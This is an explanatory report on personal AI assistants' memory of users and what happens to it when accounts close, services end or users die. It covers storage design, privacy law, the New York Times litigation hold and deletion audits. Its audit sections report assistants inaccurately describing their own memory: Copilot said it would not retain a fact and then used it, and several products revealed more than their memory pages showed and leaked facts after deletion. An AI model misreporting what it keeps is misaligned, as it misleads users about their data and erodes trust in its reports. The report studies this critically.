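# What a personal AI assistant should do with its memory of a user when the relationship ends

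## What an assistant remembers and how a relationship with it ends

A personal AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that one person uses over months or years for questions, writing, planning and errands. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot are the best known. All four now carry information from one conversation to the next, so users do not have to explain their job, diet or family every time. An assistant's accumulated memory of a user is everything it keeps about them beyond one conversation, in whatever form.

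An assistant's memory of a user can outlast the user's relationship with it. People close their accounts, switch to a rival product, separate from a partner they shared a device with, leave the employer who paid for the subscription, or die. Companies also shut services down. Someone then has to decide what happens to the memory, and that decision should depend on what the memory contains, where the copies are, and whom it concerns.

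### Where the memory sits

Telling an assistant something does not normally change the underlying language model. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), an explainer from the law firm ZwillGen, distinguishes three things that people call memory: what the model learned in training, which is stored in billions of numerical parameters, or weights; the context, which is the text available to the model during the current exchange; and whatever the application stores for later. An assistant seems to remember because its software fetches stored notes and adds them to the context along with the user's new message.

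*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models memory in its simplest form, as a set of short text statements, M = {m₁, …, mₙ}. When the user types a query q, the model receives the prompt p = [M ∥ q], the statements followed by the query. The prompt therefore includes every statement, even those unrelated to the query, and any of them can influence the answer. On 200 test cases built to provoke this kind of leak, the median failure rate across 18 models was 53%. The team searched for cases that make models fail, so this figure does not indicate how often such leaks happen in daily use.

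ChatGPT shows how the stored notes have changed. OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024 and launched it that April. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2024) describes the original design, a list of short facts called saved memories, which were stored separately from the chats they came from. Users could ask ChatGPT to save something, or it could save a detail unasked. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through the chat history and selects what to carry forward. OpenAI began rolling out a much stronger version on 4 June 2026, a date confirmed by *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026). This version writes and keeps rewriting a profile called a memory summary. Some users can still switch back to the old list.

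OpenAI's *Dreaming* uses a trip as an example of the rewriting. Before the trip, the memory records that the user is going to Singapore in July. Afterwards, it records that the user went there in July 2026, a sentence the user never typed. A person could usually guess which message had produced an entry in the 2024 list, but an item in the summary may draw on many conversations. The summary on screen is also only "a high-level view" of what the system can draw on, according to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*.

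A single remark can be stored in several places. Suppose a user with a sore throat asks about antibiotics and adds, "I am allergic to penicillin." The chat history keeps the sentence word for word. ChatGPT may also write a saved memory from it, and the background process may work it into the health lines of the summary. If the application indexes old chats for search, it may also store the remark as an embedding, a string of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a search prompted by a question about ear infections next year can find the old chat even if the two share no words. The same fact may also be in a hospital letter that the user uploaded to Library, ChatGPT's file store, or in a pharmacy's email if the user has connected Gmail.

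Other copies are harder for the user to see. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for a time for safety and debugging, and it may still use context for some limited safety purposes in rare, high-risk situations after a user turns memory off. Providers of online services also commonly keep backups in case of failure, though OpenAI's help page on memory does not mention them. If the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on in a personal account, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models, and anything a model learns that way is spread through its weights rather than stored in an identifiable place. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office has warned in draft guidance that erasing data from a model may be impossible without retraining or deleting the model.

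Deleting one of these copies mostly leaves the others in place. A ChatGPT user who wants the allergy gone has to delete the saved memory and the chat where it first came up, then remove it from the summary, any other chats, Library and connected apps. The "Don't mention this again" button reduces future references but doesn't delete any source. Even deleting every copy may not be enough. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) found that five commercial assistants showed users about 20% less than they stored and revealed some of it even after full deletion. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that a deleted fact can often be inferred from other messages that never state it.

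At launch, OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unprompted. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 saved-memory entries from 80 users who had requested their ChatGPT data under European law and donated it. Only 4% of the entries followed a message containing a word such as "remember" or "store". ChatGPT saved the other 96% unprompted, though the true share is probably a little lower because a word search misses requests phrased in other ways. Health information appeared in the saved memories of 35% of participants. The content figures are rougher than the count of entries, because a language model sorted the entries by content and agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on a sample. All these figures describe the older list of saved memories, and the rewritten summary could differ.

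### What the user said and what the system concluded

Of those entries, 52% held psychological information: goals, beliefs, and feelings. One example recorded a user's fear of failure over major career decisions. Such an entry might repeat what the user typed, or it might be inferred data, meaning something the system concluded about the user. Dash and colleagues found that 84% of entries rested directly on what the user had written, while the rest went further.

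Companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner, tend to go further deliberately. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) read the code and prompts of twelve open-source projects, and mainly compared four companions with four assistants built on much the same machinery. The instructions for GAIA, an assistant, tell it to use the user's own statements as evidence about the user and exclude anything it claimed itself, so that its guesses aren't later treated as facts. Miru, a companion, stores impressions that the model forms from dialogue. It also keeps a running account of how the relationship has developed, including how the user responded when the app made contact first. Another companion, pulse, keeps separate records of its own character, the user and the bond between them, and tells the model to rework any record that hasn't changed for 30 days.

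The two groups overlap. The companion N.E.K.O records the user's corrections, and Sentient, an assistant, stores facts about health and relationships. Feng and colleagues did not run the systems, and the commercial products are closed-source, so the study shows which designs exist but cannot establish what Replika or ChatGPT does. Still, it shows that a user who stops using an app like Miru leaves behind a description of herself that she did not write or confirm and may never have seen.

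An assistant's conclusions about a user can also be wrong. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the system wrongly infers that the user no longer has the allergy. The same mistake about a penicillin allergy could hurt someone. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to correct it. California's privacy law expressly counts inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information. Privacy law can therefore cover an assistant's conclusions as well as a user's statements, even though the user may not know those conclusions exist.

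### The endings, and what anyone can do with the memory

The relationship ends most simply when the user decides to stop, whether by closing the account, moving to another assistant or saying goodbye to a companion. That user can inspect at least part of the memory and give instructions. When the provider stops the service, the user can still act but has to follow the company's timetable, and after a bankruptcy there may be nobody left to answer a request. When a couple who share an account or a household device separate, the memory contains information from both people, who may want opposite things done with it. When a job ends, the employer usually controls the work account, including any private remarks the worker typed into it. When the user dies, relatives may ask for conversations that the user never expected anyone to read.

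Whoever decides has five things to choose from.

- Delete the memory, ideally in every place where a copy sits.
- Export it, which gives the user a file but leaves the provider's copy where it was.
- Keep it but lock it, so that it stays in storage and the assistant cannot draw on it. A legal hold, which is a duty to preserve data because of a lawsuit or court order, can force this on a provider who would otherwise have deleted.
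- Transfer it to someone else, such as a former partner, an employer or an heir.
- Keep using it, whether to personalise answers for whoever has the account now, to train models, or to run a chatbot that imitates the person.

Several of these combine. A user can export a memory and then delete it, and different entries in one memory can go different ways.

Three terms from the GDPR come up in almost every dispute about these choices.

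The right to erasure, in Article 17, lets people have their personal data deleted. It applies on listed grounds, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose, or when the person withdraws the consent that the organisation relied on to use it. Exceptions include data that the organisation has a legal duty to keep and data needed for a legal claim.

Article 20 gives people the right to data portability, which means they can receive their personal data in a structured, commonly used, machine-readable format and pass it to another service. The right covers data that the person "provided", where the organisation processes it automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. A sentence the user typed fits that wording easily, but a conclusion the system drew fits it poorly.

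A person claiming either right has to claim it against the controller, which is whoever decides why and how personal data is used. The controller is normally the assistant's provider for a personal account and the employer for a workplace account, where the provider acts on the employer's instructions.

### Six entries in one memory

Maya is an invented user. She works in sales for a packaging firm, is married to Tom, and has used the same assistant at home and at work for two years. Its memory of her contains six entries.

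| Entry | How it got there | Who besides Maya has a claim |
|---|---|---|
| She is allergic to penicillin | She said so | Nobody, though a doctor or carer might one day need it |
| Her mother's diagnosis | She said so, asking how to help | Her mother, whose health it describes |
| A client's price list | She uploaded a file | The client, and Maya's employer |
| A mortgage held jointly with Tom | She said so, asking about rates | Tom, as co-borrower |
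| She is unhappy in her marriage | The system inferred it | Tom, whom it also concerns |
| She prefers short answers | She said so, or the system noticed | Nobody |

Only the allergy and the preference for short answers concern Maya alone. Three of the other entries contain third-party data, which is information in a user's memory about someone else. Her mother never used the assistant and probably does not know that it holds her diagnosis. Tom already knows about the mortgage, so giving him that entry would reveal little, but giving him the one about the marriage could do real damage whether or not it is true. The price list doesn't seem to be personal data. The client has an interest in keeping it confidential, but privacy law offers little protection for that.

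The entry about Maya's marriage is the hardest to handle. She did not write it, so she may not know to ask for its removal. Even if she finds and deletes it, the chats the system inferred it from may still be in her history, and a background process that rereads old chats could infer it again. The entry also describes her spouse, who took no part in those chats.

### What users want forgotten

There is only a little evidence on what real users would do with entries like these. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall something they had told an AI assistant and later wished it would forget. The survey included only English-speaking adults in the United States who had used such a system for at least a month and had already had this experience. It asked for one incident and allowed up to three, and 146 people described 179. Three researchers independently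 coded the first 30 incidents and agreed on 14 categories. Two of them then coded the rest and added one more category. No new category appeared after the first 143 incidents, though the team recruited another 50 people to check.

Some of the 15 categories of things people regret telling an assistant are familiar: identifying details, health, money, legal proceedings, sex, ethnic background, and religious or political belief. Others are things that privacy law does not single out, such as loneliness and shame, a low opinion of oneself, traumatic events, friction with friends or colleagues, and a job search that the current employer does not know about. The rest are romantic relationships, family matters and stigmatised activities. Because the survey screened for people who already wanted something forgotten, Xu and colleagues do not treat the frequency of any category as an estimate of how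 common the wish is.

Maya's entries about the allergy, the diagnosis, the mortgage and the marriage clearly fit the list. The price list fits poorly because the work-related category covers harm to the user's own career, not harm to a client. This may be because the question was about people's own disclosures. Later in the study, one participant remarked that the label "personal identifying" encourages users to think only of themselves and overlook details about someone else.

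That later part tested a prototype called FENCE with 15 people. FENCE lets users choose categories in advance and then keeps any conversation that touches them out of memory. Each participant also tried an ordinary design, in which the system saves first and the user manages what was saved afterwards. With the ordinary design, only three of the 15 found the memory settings unaided. Seven asked the chatbot to forget, and two deleted the conversation. Twelve of the 15 found FENCE's handling of memory easier to understand. They also rated it more usable and more trustworthy, though the apparent reduction in mental effort was too small to be statistically reliable. The sessions lasted an hour and used made-up scenarios, so they provide little evidence of how people would manage a memory that has built up over two years.

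Participants did not want every match blocked. Some agreed that a message was sensitive but still objected to losing the whole conversation over it. Xu and colleagues give the example of a person who may want health information kept out in general but an allergy kept in. A rule that treats all of Maya's health entries alike would mishandle at least one of them.

Providers handle sensitive information differently. OpenAI warns that memory can include sensitive information the user shares, and points users who do not want that to temporary chats. In August 2026 Anthropic set Claude's memory to leave out topics such as health, race, religion, politics and gender identity by default, with tighter limits on government identifiers and account numbers. Xu and colleagues note that Anthropic's public description does not mention emotional vulnerability or conflict with other people. Based on that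 description, Claude would leave out Maya's allergy, the health fact she would most likely want kept, but might well keep the conclusion that she is unhappy in her marriage.

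## A user closes a ChatGPT account

Suppose Maya wants to close her personal ChatGPT account. On the web, she signs in, opens Settings, selects Account and then Delete, enters her email address or phone number, types DELETE and selects "Permanently delete my account". OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account* describes these steps and a Privacy Portal for people who cannot sign in but can still verify the email address or phone number on the account. Closing the account also ends her subscription if OpenAI bills her directly, but she has to cancel separately if Apple bills her.

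Maya loses access at once, and OpenAI does not reactivate deleted accounts. After 30 days she can open a new account with the same email address. If she wants a copy of anything, she has to make it before she closes her account.

### What goes and what stays

OpenAI promises to delete the account's data within 30 days, with exceptions. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a single deleted chat disappears from the user's view immediately, and OpenAI schedules the copy on its systems for permanent deletion within 30 days. The chat may still exist during that time, but OpenAI's support staff will not restore it. In its notes for business customers, OpenAI says backups may hold a deleted Library file for up to 30 days more, but it gives no separate backup period for personal accounts.

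OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists what the company may keep for longer, including payment records and a record of the erasure request itself, which OpenAI keeps to show that it complied. The company may also keep material from accounts it banned for breaking its rules, and anything that a subpoena or other legal duty covers.

Closing the account does not remove chats that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from it because the user allowed training. This is the exception to deletion most likely to affect an ordinary user. For Maya, the "Improve the model for everyone" setting may have mattered more than anything she does on the day she leaves. De-identifying a long chat also takes more than removing a name, since a conversation about a packaging saleswoman, her husband Tom and the size of their mortgage might still point to her.

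Unlike closing the account, deleting every chat leaves saved memories in place, because they are separate records. If Maya deletes an old conversation about a sore throat, ChatGPT will still have a saved memory about the penicillin. That suits her if she is only tidying up, but not if she leaves believing that everything is gone. The client's price list may also still be in Library.

ChatGPT's memory controls each delete only part of what it keeps about a user. "Delete and turn off memory" removes what the memory summary shows but not the chats, and OpenAI says ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats if the user turns memory back on. Some users also have a separate setting that lets ChatGPT refer to past chats. Turning it off schedules what ChatGPT derived from those chats for deletion within 30 days, but leaves the chats and the saved memories. Only closing the account is meant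 to delete everything together, and users cannot check whether every copy is deleted.

### Claude, Gemini and accounts that people abandon

Anthropic's rules for Claude are similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic removes a deleted conversation from the user's history immediately and from its back-end systems within 30 days, unless it needs the conversation to enforce its policies or comply with the law. If the user allows training, Anthropic may keep de-identified data for up to five years. Anthropic (2025) introduced that period only for new and resumed chats. The retention section of OpenAI's European policy sets no comparable limit on de-identified chats.

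Gemini is one service within a Google account, so a user can delete Gemini activity and keep the account. Under the rules it published in 2025, Google deleted Gemini activity after 18 months unless the user chose another period. It kept human-reviewed chats for up to three years, disconnected from the account, even if the user deleted the originals. Google says full deletion from its systems generally takes about two months, often including a recovery period of up to a month.

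Many people never close an account and just stop opening the app. OpenAI's terms, as recorded by ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks such documents, let the company close a free account after more than a year of inactivity, with advance notice. The European terms quoted by ConductAtlas add that the notice is meant to let the user export their data. OpenAI does not promise to close inactive accounts, and the rule does not cover someone who has forgotten to cancel a subscription. Google may delete a personal account after two years without use, but a person who stops using Gemini and still reads Gmail is using the account. Of these rules, only Gemini's 18-month default automatically deletes an absent user's chats on a fixed schedule.

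### What the law requires

Article 17 of the GDPR gives six grounds for erasure:

- The organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose.
- The person withdraws consent, and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data.
- The person objects to a use that rests on the organisation's "legitimate interests", and the organisation has no overriding reason to continue. An objection to direct marketing succeeds without that test.
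- The organisation used the data unlawfully.
- EU or national law requires erasure.
- An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

Which ground applies depends on the legal basis the provider gives for using the data. OpenAI's European policy cites its contract with the user as the basis for answering questions, a mixture of contract and legitimate interests for personalising the service, and consent mainly for personalised advertising. If Maya lived in Europe, withdrawing consent would therefore do little to get the assistant's memory of her deleted. Her better argument would be that the contract has ended and OpenAI no longer needs the data to carry it out. She could also object to whatever OpenAI keeps on the basis of legitimate interests.

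The organisation must erase the data without undue delay and has one month to tell the person what it has done. It can extend this deadline by two months if requests are complex or numerous. It can refuse to erase data it needs for free expression, a duty under EU or national law, public health, certain archiving and research, or legal claims.

California gives consumers the right to have a business delete personal information it "collected from" them. The business has 45 days to respond and can take another 45. The exceptions are broader than Europe's and include security, debugging, legal duties and some internal uses the consumer would reasonably expect. State regulations also let the business de-identify the information instead of erasing it, and delay deleting backup copies until it next restores or uses them.

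The two laws differ on inferred data. Article 17 covers personal data "concerning" a person, whether or not that person supplied it. In *Nowak* (2017) the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were personal data about the candidate, and the conclusion that Maya is unhappy in her marriage seems similar. In California, inferences used to profile a consumer count as personal information, and the Attorney General concluded in 2022 that people can ask to see them. Their right to have them deleted is less certain, because it covers information collected from the consumer, and a conclusion the company generated may not qualify. A company might have to show Maya the entry about her marriage but could still argue that it need not delete it. OpenAI's promise on closing an account does not distinguish between inferred and collected data, so it may cover more of a Californian's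 data than the statute does.

Neither law exempts chats merely because a company has used them for training. European law treats a stored training copy as Maya's personal data, even without her name, if somebody could still link it to her. It is harder to determine whether the model's weights contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in December 2024 that a developer who calls a model anonymous must show that the chance of getting personal data out of it is insignificant. Under California's law, since 2025, personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it. Neither rule specifies how a provider should remove one person's chats from a trained model. In practice, closing an account can keep Maya's chats out of future training but is unlikely to undo past training.

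### The court order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied its articles to train their models and that ChatGPT reproduced those articles for users. Evidence on the second point would be in ChatGPT's output logs, so the Times and the other publishers suing with it wanted the logs kept. In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge managing the evidence, refused to order OpenAI to keep all the logs, but asked whether it could segregate or anonymise the chats of users who had asked for deletion.

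The user who closed her ChatGPT account did not get a clear answer about what would happen to her data. On 13 May 2025, *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, whether at a user's request or to comply with a privacy law. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

OpenAI's ongoing duty to preserve logs ended on 26 September 2025 under a court-approved agreement, the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI no longer had to keep logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It agreed to retain the other logs it had already set aside, and to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of web domains listed by the plaintiffs.

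An October 2025 update to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) describes the remaining material as limited user data from April to September 2025. Only a small legal and security team can access it. The data begins in April although the order came in May, probably because chats that users had deleted in mid-April were still in the 30-day period awaiting permanent deletion.

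A separate order required OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats, not just keep them. The plaintiffs had asked for 120 million but accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample and offered to search it for relevant conversations instead. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million, de-identified. Stein affirmed her orders on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported that he rejected the argument that handing over the chats would invade users' privacy. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his view that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance.

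The two orders covered different accounts. The details of the sample come from Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) and the law firm Anderson Kill.

| | Order to keep deleted chats | Order to hand over 20 million chats |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the data | April to September 2025 | December 2022 to November 2024 |
| Free, Plus and Pro | Covered | Covered |
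| Team, later renamed Business | Covered | Exempt |
| Enterprise and Edu | Exempt | Exempt |
| API, which other companies use to build on OpenAI's models | Covered, unless the customer had a zero-retention agreement | Exempt |
| Deleted and temporary chats | Covered | Left out |
| Who can see the data | A small team at OpenAI | The news plaintiffs, under access controls |

OpenAI has since complied with the second order, according to its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. It took two attempts because the first version, in December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions and Wang called it unusable. In March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that these dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text. OpenAI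 had to de-identify them too, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026).

In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to sanction OpenAI, alleging that it had kept deleting logs in violation of the May 2025 order and had replaced more than a million chats in the 20 million sample because the originals were gone. OpenAI answered in August that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). If the allegation is true, some users' chats were deleted as they had asked only because OpenAI violated the order.

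At the start of November 2026, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's October 2025 update gave no end date for the locked data.

### Was the hold justified?

Courts impose legal holds because a company that is being sued could otherwise lose the evidence against it by following its usual deletion schedule. Wang was specifically concerned that users would delete evidence themselves. Her second order, issued three days after the first, repeated a hypothetical she had put to OpenAI in January, in which a user finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the chats (Wang, 2025, *Order*). If enough users did that, the surviving chats would understate the copying, and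 a sample drawn from them would mislead the court. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein found it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats for this reason.

OpenAI (2025) replied in its June 2025 objection that the plaintiffs had no evidence of anyone doing this, and that tens of billions of retained chats were available to test the claim. It also described what people tell ChatGPT, from household budgets to a relative's illness. Those who had deleted such chats, or used a temporary chat, had relied on a promise that the text would be gone in 30 days, and they could not take back what they had written when the promise was not kept.

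They also weren't parties to the case. The president of one company, Spark Innovations, tried to intervene in May 2025 to oppose the hold, as Law360's *OpenAI: ChatGPT Output Preservation ‘Unprecedented’ Privacy Violation* reported, but Wang turned him down. That left OpenAI to speak for its users, although it had an obvious interest in keeping the logs away from the plaintiffs. When it later resisted handing over the 20 million chats, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called its privacy argument a pretext. Users still lost privacy, even if the plaintiffs were right about OpenAI's motives.

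The hold was defensible but wider than Wang's reasoning required. She wanted to know whether deleted chats differ from retained ones, which a random sample could have shown. Suppose OpenAI had set aside one million of the chats due for deletion. If one chat in 10,000 reproduced an article, the sample would contain about 100 of them, enough for a rough comparison with the retained chats, and OpenAI could have deleted everything else on schedule. However, a sample would miss most individual instances of copying, which the plaintiffs might want to prove one by one. Wang did encourage both sides to propose limits, and *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* interprets the October agreement as a sign that courts will narrow such orders once they have a fuller record. The agreement came late for users outside Europe, because their chats that had already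 been set aside were still kept.

Users' deletion rights also depended on where they lived. California law makes an exception for legal obligations, including federal court orders. The GDPR's matching exception covers only obligations under EU or member-state law, so an order from New York does not qualify by itself. OpenAI might have relied on the GDPR's separate exception for legal claims. When it publicly addressed whether the order violated the GDPR, OpenAI said only that it had to follow the law and that the demand did not fit its privacy standards.

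### Immediate deletion or a grace period

Data that a user has deleted can stay on OpenAI's systems for up to 30 days. In May 2026 the company told the court that it keeps even material marked for deletion for that long "so that we can go back", a remark that the News Plaintiffs quote in their July motion. A user who closes her account cannot undo the closure. A grace period would let her do so until the time ran out, and the assistant would stop using its memory of her as soon as she closed the account. Meta already gives people who delete a Facebook account 30 days to change their minds.

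The obvious reason for a grace period before deletion is that users may regret closing their accounts. Nobody seems to have published figures on how often this happens, so it is hard to say how much weight it deserves. But two years of context takes a long time to rebuild, and people sometimes close accounts after a quarrel or in a bad week.

The risk of hijacking is a reason both for and against a grace period. If someone broke into Maya's account and deleted it, a grace period would let her restore it. But she might be closing the account because someone else has her password, and if signing in is enough to restore it, that person can bring back everything she tried to delete. Restoring an account should therefore require stronger proof of identity than a password, and the provider should alert the owner through a contact detail that was on file before the closure.

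A grace period also leaves data available to a court. The 2025 order apparently covered chats that users had deleted weeks before. OpenAI already allows itself 30 days to delete data, so a 30-day grace period would add no time. A 90-day period would triple the wait and, in Europe, would be hard to reconcile with the duty to erase data without undue delay. Even 30 days is too long for someone who is sure they want their data erased now. The best default is probably a locked 30-day period that users can choose to skip. A hijacker could abuse that option too, so the provider should ask for the same stronger proof before skipping the period.

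Cancelling an account closure shouldn't automatically reactivate the assistant's memory of the user. Suppose Maya cancels after three weeks because she needs help with a letter, and the assistant starts using its old memory of her again. It might quote a client's price that has since changed, or soften its tone because of what it had concluded about her marriage, while Tom reads over her shoulder. She should start with none of the old memory in use and choose which entries to restore. The system's own conclusions should be marked as such so that she can leave them out.

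## Two tests of whether deleted memory is gone

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days, but users cannot inspect the companies' systems to check. They can only ask the assistant what it still remembers. In June and July 2026, Jarin and colleagues did this systematically with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika in an audit called FORGETMENOT.

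### Asking the assistant after deleting everything

The audit used two invented people, each with 83 personal attributes in 11 categories, including passport number, blood type, drinking habits and divorce. A language model made up the values, with instructions to keep them rare but plausible, such as an unusual chronic illness in a young adult. Researchers call planted values like these canaries. If an assistant later produces one, the value probably came from the account and not from general knowledge.

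A script then played these people in conversations with each product, using free accounts. In one set of conversations, they mentioned the facts in passing while asking for help with an email or a budget, and never asked the assistant to remember anything. In another, they asked for help with a pasted text, such as a personal note, that happened to contain a word like "remember". Including the questioning that followed, there were about 3,800 sessions.

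Jarin and colleagues questioned the assistants with the chats and stored memories intact, with only the chats deleted, and with both deleted. Some questions were direct, like "Do you remember my blood type?" Others asked for help with a task that needed the fact, or pressed for a quick answer.

With the chats deleted and the memories kept, ChatGPT still had 67 of the 83 attributes (81%) from conversations in which nobody had asked it to remember them. Copilot had 40%, Gemini 34% and Claude 31%. The pasted texts raised Copilot's share to 65% and Claude's to 47%. Claude kept no identifiers from the ordinary conversations but half of those in the pasted texts, including phone numbers and email addresses.

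The products' memory pages showed much less than this. After the ordinary conversations, ChatGPT's page listed 33 attributes, while direct questions brought out 59. Gemini's and Copilot's pages listed none, while direct questions brought out 25 and 29. Only Claude's page listed as many attributes as its answers revealed. The average gap was 21 percentage points. Because the pages showed only about 21% of the attributes, users could see roughly half of what a direct question would have revealed.

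Asking "What do you remember about me?" isn't a reliable check either. Claude named five attributes in reply, fewer than a quarter of those on its memory page. Copilot denied storing a birth date, then gave it when prompted indirectly.

Finally, the team deleted both the chats and the memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. The table gives the share of answers that still disclosed the fact.

| | Ordinary chats, direct questions | Ordinary chats, indirect prompts | Pasted texts, direct questions | Pasted texts, indirect prompts | Mean |
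|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 6.4% | 28.3% | 9.9% | 17.8% |
| Replika | 13.4% | 12.1% | 17.8% | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 23.8% | 13.7% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 0.0% | 2.9% | 7.9% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 0.6% | 0.3% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.1% |

These figures are shares of answers, so ChatGPT's mean of 17.8% doesn't measure how much of its memory survived. The direct questions give a better idea of what deletion achieved. When asked directly about the ordinary chats, ChatGPT disclosed the fact in 35.0% of its answers before its stored memories were deleted and in 26.7% afterward, so deleting them had only a modest effect. The facts it disclosed included a visa approval, a history of ulcerative colitis and an estrangement from parents. Replika still disclosed mental illness and self-harm.

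Deleting Copilot's stored memories barely changed its rate on direct questions about facts from the ordinary chats, which went from 24.8% to 23.8%, but the same controls cut the rate for facts from the pasted texts from 33.3% to 1.9%. It looks as if deletion worked in some accounts and failed, or had not finished, in others, rather than that it consistently left some memory behind. The test used only two invented people, so one failed deletion could change a product's average a lot.

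### Whether the leakage is real

The audit shows that assistants were still using material two days after the user had deleted it. OpenAI and Anthropic allow themselves 30 days for erasure, so the audit cannot show that either company broke that promise. OpenAI warns that deletions and memory updates can take time to propagate, but doesn't say how long. Asking the same questions again on day 31 would show whether the deletion had failed or was only slow.

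ChatGPT may also have kept a copy somewhere the team did not clear. The team deleted the chats and used the delete-all option for saved memories, but during those weeks OpenAI was moving free accounts to its rewritten memory summary, which has its own delete control. If a test account switched over during the study, the summary could have survived. That would make the result less of a technical failure, but a user who followed the same steps could also be left with an undeleted summary. In Gemini, the option to delete memories was unavailable, so the team could delete only the chats. Claude's figures are for the memory system that Anthropic replaced in August 2026.

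Lucky guesses are another possible explanation. The team could have measured them by putting the same questions to an account that had never received the facts, but they report no such control. An assistant would sometimes guess correctly when an attribute has only a few likely values, such as gender, blood type or relationship status, but it would hardly guess ulcerative colitis. Gemini and Claude also disclosed almost nothing when asked the same direct questions about the ordinary chats, so the questions can't have revealed the answers. Guessing probably accounts for only a small part of the figures for ChatGPT and Replika.

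Grading errors matter more for the low scores. GPT-4.1 graded the answers and agreed with human annotators on 99% of a sample of 500. If every error counted a refusal as a disclosure, the errors would add about one percentage point. That is small next to ChatGPT's 26.7%, but it could account for all of Claude's 0.6% (about three answers in 500) on the ordinary chats. Jarin and colleagues conclude that all five products leaked after deletion. The evidence is strong for ChatGPT and Replika, patchy for Copilot and fairly weak for Claude.

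All these accounts stayed open, so the audit provides little evidence about what happens when a user closes one. Closing an account is supposed to delete everything together, so whatever survives in an open account may disappear when the account closes. A user can't question the assistant through a closed account, but OpenAI allows them to open a new ChatGPT account with the same email address after 30 days, and they could ask the same questions there. If the assistant remembered nothing, that would show that the new account had no link to the old data, but only an auditor with access to OpenAI's storage could establish that the company had erased it.

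### Why deleting the matching messages is not enough

FORGETMENOT measures leakage from the outside and doesn't identify its cause. One likely cause is that the assistant used the fact in later replies, which remain after the user deletes the message that stated it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives an example from Gemini, which lets users delete single messages. A user told Gemini "I live in Paris" and asked about a nearby river, swimming and museums, then deleted the messages that named the city. Gemini's replies about the dangers of swimming in the Seine and a list of museums beginning with the Louvre remained. When the user then asked for a job application paragraph that included a preferred city, Gemini wrote that it was Paris.

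Copilot failed in a simpler way. It removed a sensitive fact from its saved memories and said it would not retain the fact, then referred to it again because the original chat still existed.

Searching for messages with a similar meaning does not solve the problem. Ohrimenko tried this on 20 invented people who had each asked an assistant to forget one fact. When the search was loose enough to delete nearly every trace of that fact, the assistant could answer only 26% of questions about the facts people wanted to keep. With a stricter search, it answered 86% of those questions, but also 9% of the questions about the fact it was supposed to forget. The best setting also varied from one set of conversations to another, so a provider could not rely on one chosen in advance.

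Ohrimenko's solution is to track what the model saw when it wrote each reply, whatever the reply happens to say. If a message was in the context, it might have influenced the reply, so the reply has to go too. Other replies may in turn have had that reply in their context, and they have to go as well. The result is the message's dependence set:

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′) for every reply m′ that had m in its context.

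In an example conversation of eight messages, the user writes the odd-numbered ones and the model replies with the even-numbered ones. Message 1 is "I live in Paris". Which other messages must be deleted along with it depends on how much of the conversation the model saw when it wrote each reply.

| | If the model sees the whole history | If the model sees only relevant messages |
|---|---|---|
| Context for reply 2 | 1 | 1 |
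| Context for reply 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Context for reply 6 | 1 to 5 | 5 |
| Context for reply 8 | 1 to 7 | 1, 7 |
| Replies deleted along with message 1 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 8 |

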